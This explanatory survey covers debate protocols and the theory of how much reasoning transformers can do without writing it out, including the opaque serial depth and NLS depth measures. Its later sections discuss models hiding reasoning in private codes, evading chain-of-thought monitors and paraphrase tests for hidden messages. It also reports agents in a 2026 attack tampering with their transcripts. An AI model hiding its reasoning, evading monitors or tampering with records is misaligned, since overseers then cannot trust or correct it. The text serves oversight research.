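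In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They used tasks with long texts and checkable answers, and reported misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

### The judgment at the end of the path

Each of these protocols ends with a human judge, or a model trained to imitate one, answering a question. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the players can quote the relevant passages and narrow their dispute to one study, but the judge still has to decide whether its method is clearly flawed. In the theorems, this decision counts as one step and is not checked. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong, rather than just uncertain, about some kinds of question.

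A judge can sometimes decide a debate without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues describe a dispute in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, where someone who doesn't know the terms can see that one statement follows from three others. This works if the terms have fixed rules. They were less sure that it would work for concepts that people use well but cannot define, or for verdicts that weigh many pieces of evidence. A debate can examine one piece of evidence at a time if the verdict is a simple sum, but the judge has to assess all the evidence together if the weight of each piece depends on the others, as it may in a medical diagnosis.

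The experts in Barnes and Christiano's debates knew some things from experience that they couldn't derive from anything the judge accepted. For example, an expert who has solved many physics problems may correctly feel that one approach will get messy and another won't. A network trained on millions of cases may know many things in the same way. Barnes and Christiano think that to use this knowledge, an overseer would need grounds for trusting what the network has learned from its data, and that a debate about the individual case can't supply those grounds.

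## Models that write out their steps, and the depth that stays unwritten, 2022 to 2026

Before answering, a language model usually writes a chain of thought, something like a transcript, in which each line can build on earlier ones. The more the model can compute between one written word and the next, the less of its reasoning it has to write down.

### Why a single pass is shallow

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention heads give every position a weighted average of the numbers at other positions, with larger weights where the contents match better. A small neural network then processes each position separately. A longer input makes the layers wider but does not add more layers, so *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and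 Sengupta, 2026) compares transformers with circuits of bounded depth.

In models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The top layer at the last position produces one new token, which joins the input for the next pass. Within a pass, results move only upwards through the layers, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through a written token.

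Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass over n tokens can compute only functions in TC0 if its numbers each have on the order of log n bits. A number of that size can identify any position in the input but can't store the whole input. The result holds because threshold circuits of constant depth can multiply and divide such numbers and add up n of them, and a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed number of these operations. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice.

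A model that answers immediately is therefore a shallow threshold circuit. But no one has proved that any problem with a polynomial-time algorithm lies outside TC0, so most claims about what such a model cannot do are conditional. For example, if TC0 is smaller than P, the model cannot solve systems of linear equations of every size. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that the limits they describe apply only to large enough inputs.

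### Following a shuffle

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE. Moving the third cup to the front gives CABDE. Moving the last cup to third place then gives CAEBD, and swapping the first cup with the second and the third with the fourth gives ACBED. The problem is to find the final order, given n instructions of this kind.

Writing down the order of the cups after each instruction takes n short lines, each of which depends on the one before. Counting solves parity, but it does not solve this problem, because the order of the moves matters. Mathematicians call this the word problem for the group A₅, which consists of the 60 rearrangements these moves can produce. It is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer that answers immediately can solve it for every n.

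In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 random elements of such groups. Models solved lists of every length when they wrote the running result after each element. Accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60 for A₅) when the researchers erased this text before the final answer. Models trained without a chain of thought did well only on short lists, though those with more layers could handle longer ones. Models also failed when they wrote fewer lines than there were elements.

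He and colleagues also proved that this loss does not depend on how the model is trained. If filler words or a restatement of the question replace the chain, only a constant number of passes contribute to the answer, and together they form a shallow circuit. The model therefore cannot be more accurate than the best circuit of that depth and size. For A₅, even the best such circuit does no better than guessing on long lists, if TC0 and NC1 are different.

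### Trading layers for written lines

The shuffle also has a parallel solution. Two neighbouring instructions can be combined into a single rearrangement, whatever the order of the cups, so merging in pairs reduces 1,024 instructions to one in ten rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that transformers can exploit this kind of structure. If a block of layers repeats about log n times on an input of n tokens, the model can recognize every regular language, meaning any property that a machine with a fixed number of states can decide in one reading. This covers the cups. The model can also determine whether two nodes of a graph are connected. Under standard conjectures, fixed depth is not enough for either task. Their construction also gives input sizes that an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle:

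| Layers | Regular languages, input up to | Connectivity, graphs up to |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 tokens | 128 nodes |
| 80 | about 440,000 tokens | about 2.1 billion nodes |

So an 80-layer model could in principle follow the cups through a list as long as a very long novel without writing out any steps. These figures hold for some choice of weights, which training may not find. In the paper's experiments, though, the depth that models needed to learn hard regular languages closely matched the theory.

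Written steps can replace layers, and with enough of them a transformer can compute much more than its layers alone allow. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves along its tape. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the current position, then retrieves the last symbol written there. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce a chain of t tokens on an input of length n in time on the order of t² + n², up to logarithmic factors.

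| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | only problems solvable with about log n memory |
| about n | all regular languages, and nothing that needs more than about n memory |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

The constructions assume an idealized form of attention and a slight change to how layers normalize their numbers. The advantage of writing out steps over answering immediately depends on conjectures, but the table's entries do not.

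*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that models can solve more problems by writing longer chains of thought. For any reasonable function r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0, models that write on the order of r(n)^(1+ε) tokens can solve some problems that models writing r(n) tokens cannot. For example, models can solve some problems with on the order of n^1.01 tokens that they cannot solve with n.

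The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, which, together with the simulations in both directions, implies that chains of length n⁹ are more powerful than chains of length n. It then narrows the gap by contradiction. Adding blank symbols to an input makes it longer without making the problem harder, so if n² tokens were no better than n, the same would hold for longer chains. Then n³ tokens would be no better than n², n⁴ no better than n³, and so on up to n⁹, which would make n⁹ tokens no better than n and contradict the first step. This result does not identify a practical task that needs the extra tokens.

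*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower bounds on chain length exist for specific tasks. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, by Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), proved that parity, multiplication and finding a median each need a number of written steps at least proportional to n. Deciding whether one node of a directed graph without cycles can reach another takes at least on the order of E log V steps, for E edges and V nodes. Known methods match all these bounds up to logarithmic factors.

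In these models, an attention head reads from a single position instead of averaging over many. Without a chain, such models are limited to AC0, so they cannot count. Whether parity needs a long chain therefore depends on the kind of step, as it did with AND/OR gates and threshold gates. But Amiri and colleagues mention evidence that trained transformers also often need written steps for parity and multiplication, even though both are in TC0.

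### A lower bound without conjectures

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proved that a single transformer layer cannot reliably compose two functions if their domain is too large for the layer. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the result to any fixed number of layers.

The task is a chain of lookups. For example, one table might give each person's office, another each office's supplier for each month, and a third each supplier's price for each product. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, with prices first, and names the person, month and product only at the end. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the model processes the tables before it reaches the details that determine which entries matter. It also cannot merge the tables in advance, because each lookup needs a new detail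 from the end of the prompt.

A model with L + 1 layers can do L lookups with a number of parameters that grows only like a power of log n. With L layers, the number of parameters has to grow like a power of n. The proof of this lower bound treats each layer as a round of short messages between players who each hold one table. A model with a single layer can do the task if it writes out L intermediate results.

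This result gives an exponential gap between L layers and L + 1, for every fixed L, whereas Safran's hierarchy for ReLU networks needs exponentially steep functions or exponentially distant inputs. The proof avoids the barrier for threshold circuits by relying on the fact that information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. If every position could draw on every other, about log L layers would suffice for the task.

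The theorem applies only to enormous prompts. For a model with L layers, H heads of dimension d, and p-bit numbers, the prompt length n must satisfy H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)). With 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, the product is 65,536, so even for a single layer the prompt must have at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with 78 digits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) therefore uses the bound to explain why written steps help, not to predict how actual models behave.

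None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes exponential time in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted ETH on October 26, 2026, and the next day Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a refutation formalized in Lean. Any lower bound on written steps that assumes ETH is no longer supported. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation now implies that a subexponential number of written steps is enough for 3-SAT. This makes no practical difference, because OpenAI's algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, according to Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

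### Measuring the unwritten part

An overseer can learn little about a particular model from theorems about very large n. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring the length of the longest computation a given model can do without writing anything. They call this the model's opaque serial depth.

The definition of opaque serial depth uses circuits whose gates add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, every network would count as shallow, because a giant lookup table could compute the same function. The definition also requires a choice of which points in the computation people can read. For an ordinary language model, these are the input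 and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth needed to compute any readable point from the readable points before it.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is probably infeasible, so the algorithm computes an upper bound from the network as it stands. Starting at each readable point, it traces back through all the operations that lead there, stops at the next readable points, and adds up the depth along the longest path. An operation on one or two numbers costs 1. Adding up n numbers costs log₂ n, rounded up, because many pairs can be added at the same time. Here is the calculation for a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output:

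| Part of the network | Multiplying by weights | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9, although the network has only two hidden layers. Working by hand, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found these upper bounds for the Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the context:

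| Model | Formula | At maximum context length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the context adds only 20 steps for the largest model. The researchers also published an automatic calculator, which gives bounds about 28 percent higher but takes seconds instead of hours. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers took this as a sign that such designs are shallower, but the model also has fewer layers than Gemma, 28 compared with 48.

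Other architectures can grow much faster. With L layers, activations of dimension D, T tokens and C steps of reasoning, the bounds are on the order of:

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with latent reasoning | C · L(log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people cannot read | no bound in terms of L, T and D |

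A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so a long computation can run along the whole text without appearing in it. With latent reasoning, the model feeds its final state back into its first layer instead of choosing a word. A thousand such steps in a model like Gemma 3 27B would raise the bound on unwritten depth from 11,662 to about 11.7 million.

### Which text counts as readable

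All these figures depend on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues left partly to judgment. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or whether training shaped the text mainly to imitate human writing.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the idea about training into a rule. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and wanted a measure that developers could determine before training a model. Their rule counts a point in the computation as readable if it is natural-language-rooted, which requires that:

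- the model learned in its initial training to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images
- it outputs only tokens whose meanings come from that training
- nobody has modified the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data, such as its own internal states.

Training also must not adjust these tokens as if they were continuous internal values, but it may use ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

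They also changed the circuits. In what they call an admissible circuit, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and there can be at most 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, dimension d and context length S, the resulting measure, NLS depth, is roughly

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 80 layers, a dimension of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 6,880.

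Sheffield and colleagues got a depth bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the earlier bound of 4,490 for the same model. Their gates can do several operations at once, such as multiplying two numbers by fixed weights, adding the results and applying ReLU. Depths can be compared only if they are counted by the same rules.

Among models with public weights, NLS depth closely follows the number of layers, and no model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. NLS depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, NLS depth should rise by about 22 percent a year. Developers have instead increased serial computation by having models write more.

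Two models have unusually high depth scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalization procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 to its depth. The procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't contain hidden reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high score to a flaw in their measure. Kimi-K3 is deeper because some of its layers carry an internal state from token to token, which they find somewhat concerning.

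They also worked out how various design changes would affect the measure:

| Change | Effect on NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Running all the layers k times per token (looped transformer) | k times as deep |
| Feeding internal states back in, as in Meta's COCONUT | multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
| Reasoning in new tokens with no human meaning | multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
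| Feeding in a blend of several possible words | multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
| Storing memories as internal states | grows with the longest chain of memories |
| Training the model to do several written steps in one pass | none |
| A chain of thought that becomes garbled during training | none |

Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose chain of thought is much harder to monitor than those of its predecessors, may be a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Since OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, Sheffield and colleagues consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as those models. They do not claim that greater depth made its chain of thought harder to monitor.

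### How much fits into one pass

A single pass of Gemma 3 27B can chain together at most 11,662 dependent operations, but the model may use far fewer. A shallower circuit may also compute the same function. Proving that none can would require a matching lower bound, and complexity theorists do not have that kind of proof for threshold circuits.

Depth also does not limit how much a model computes in parallel. Many operations in a single pass may contribute to a conclusion without appearing in the text. A model judging a loan application, for example, might weigh a thousand details at once and then combine them in a few further steps. If learned judgments are as easy to flatten as the distillation experiments suggest, many may fit into one pass, and the model would not need to write out its reasons. A chain of thought is most likely to be necessary for long serial work, such as planning or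 carrying out a complicated attack.

A swarm of models could do far more hidden computation if its members exchanged internal states instead of text. NLS depth does not fully capture this, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking how much total computation models can do together without communicating in readable text.

### Necessary text and honest text

Even when a model needs its chain of thought, the model's reasons may not appear in it. The theorems of He and colleagues also hold if the model writes in a private code. In their tests on the MATH-500 and AIME mathematics problems, erasing the chain reduced the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain did. The models clearly used the text, but they could get the answer from it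 even when the argument was out of order. The drop from erasing the chain does not prove that these problems require one, because nobody knows the best accuracy a shallow circuit could reach on them.

Evidence on whether models can hide their reasoning is mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which models that needed a chain of thought to do a task struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. They expect that training a model specifically to evade monitors would eventually work. According to Sheffield and colleagues, current frontier models seem to have fairly strong control over what they write in their chains of thought. They also mention that agents involved in the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face were motivated to tamper with their transcripts.

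One way to look for hidden messages in a chain is to reword it and see whether it is still as useful. Anthropic tried a version of this with Claude Mythos Preview, training an earlier form of the model on either its original chains or paraphrases of them. Performance was similar, which suggests that the exact wording carried little of the useful information. But a test of average performance could easily miss a model that hides its reasoning only in rare, important cases.
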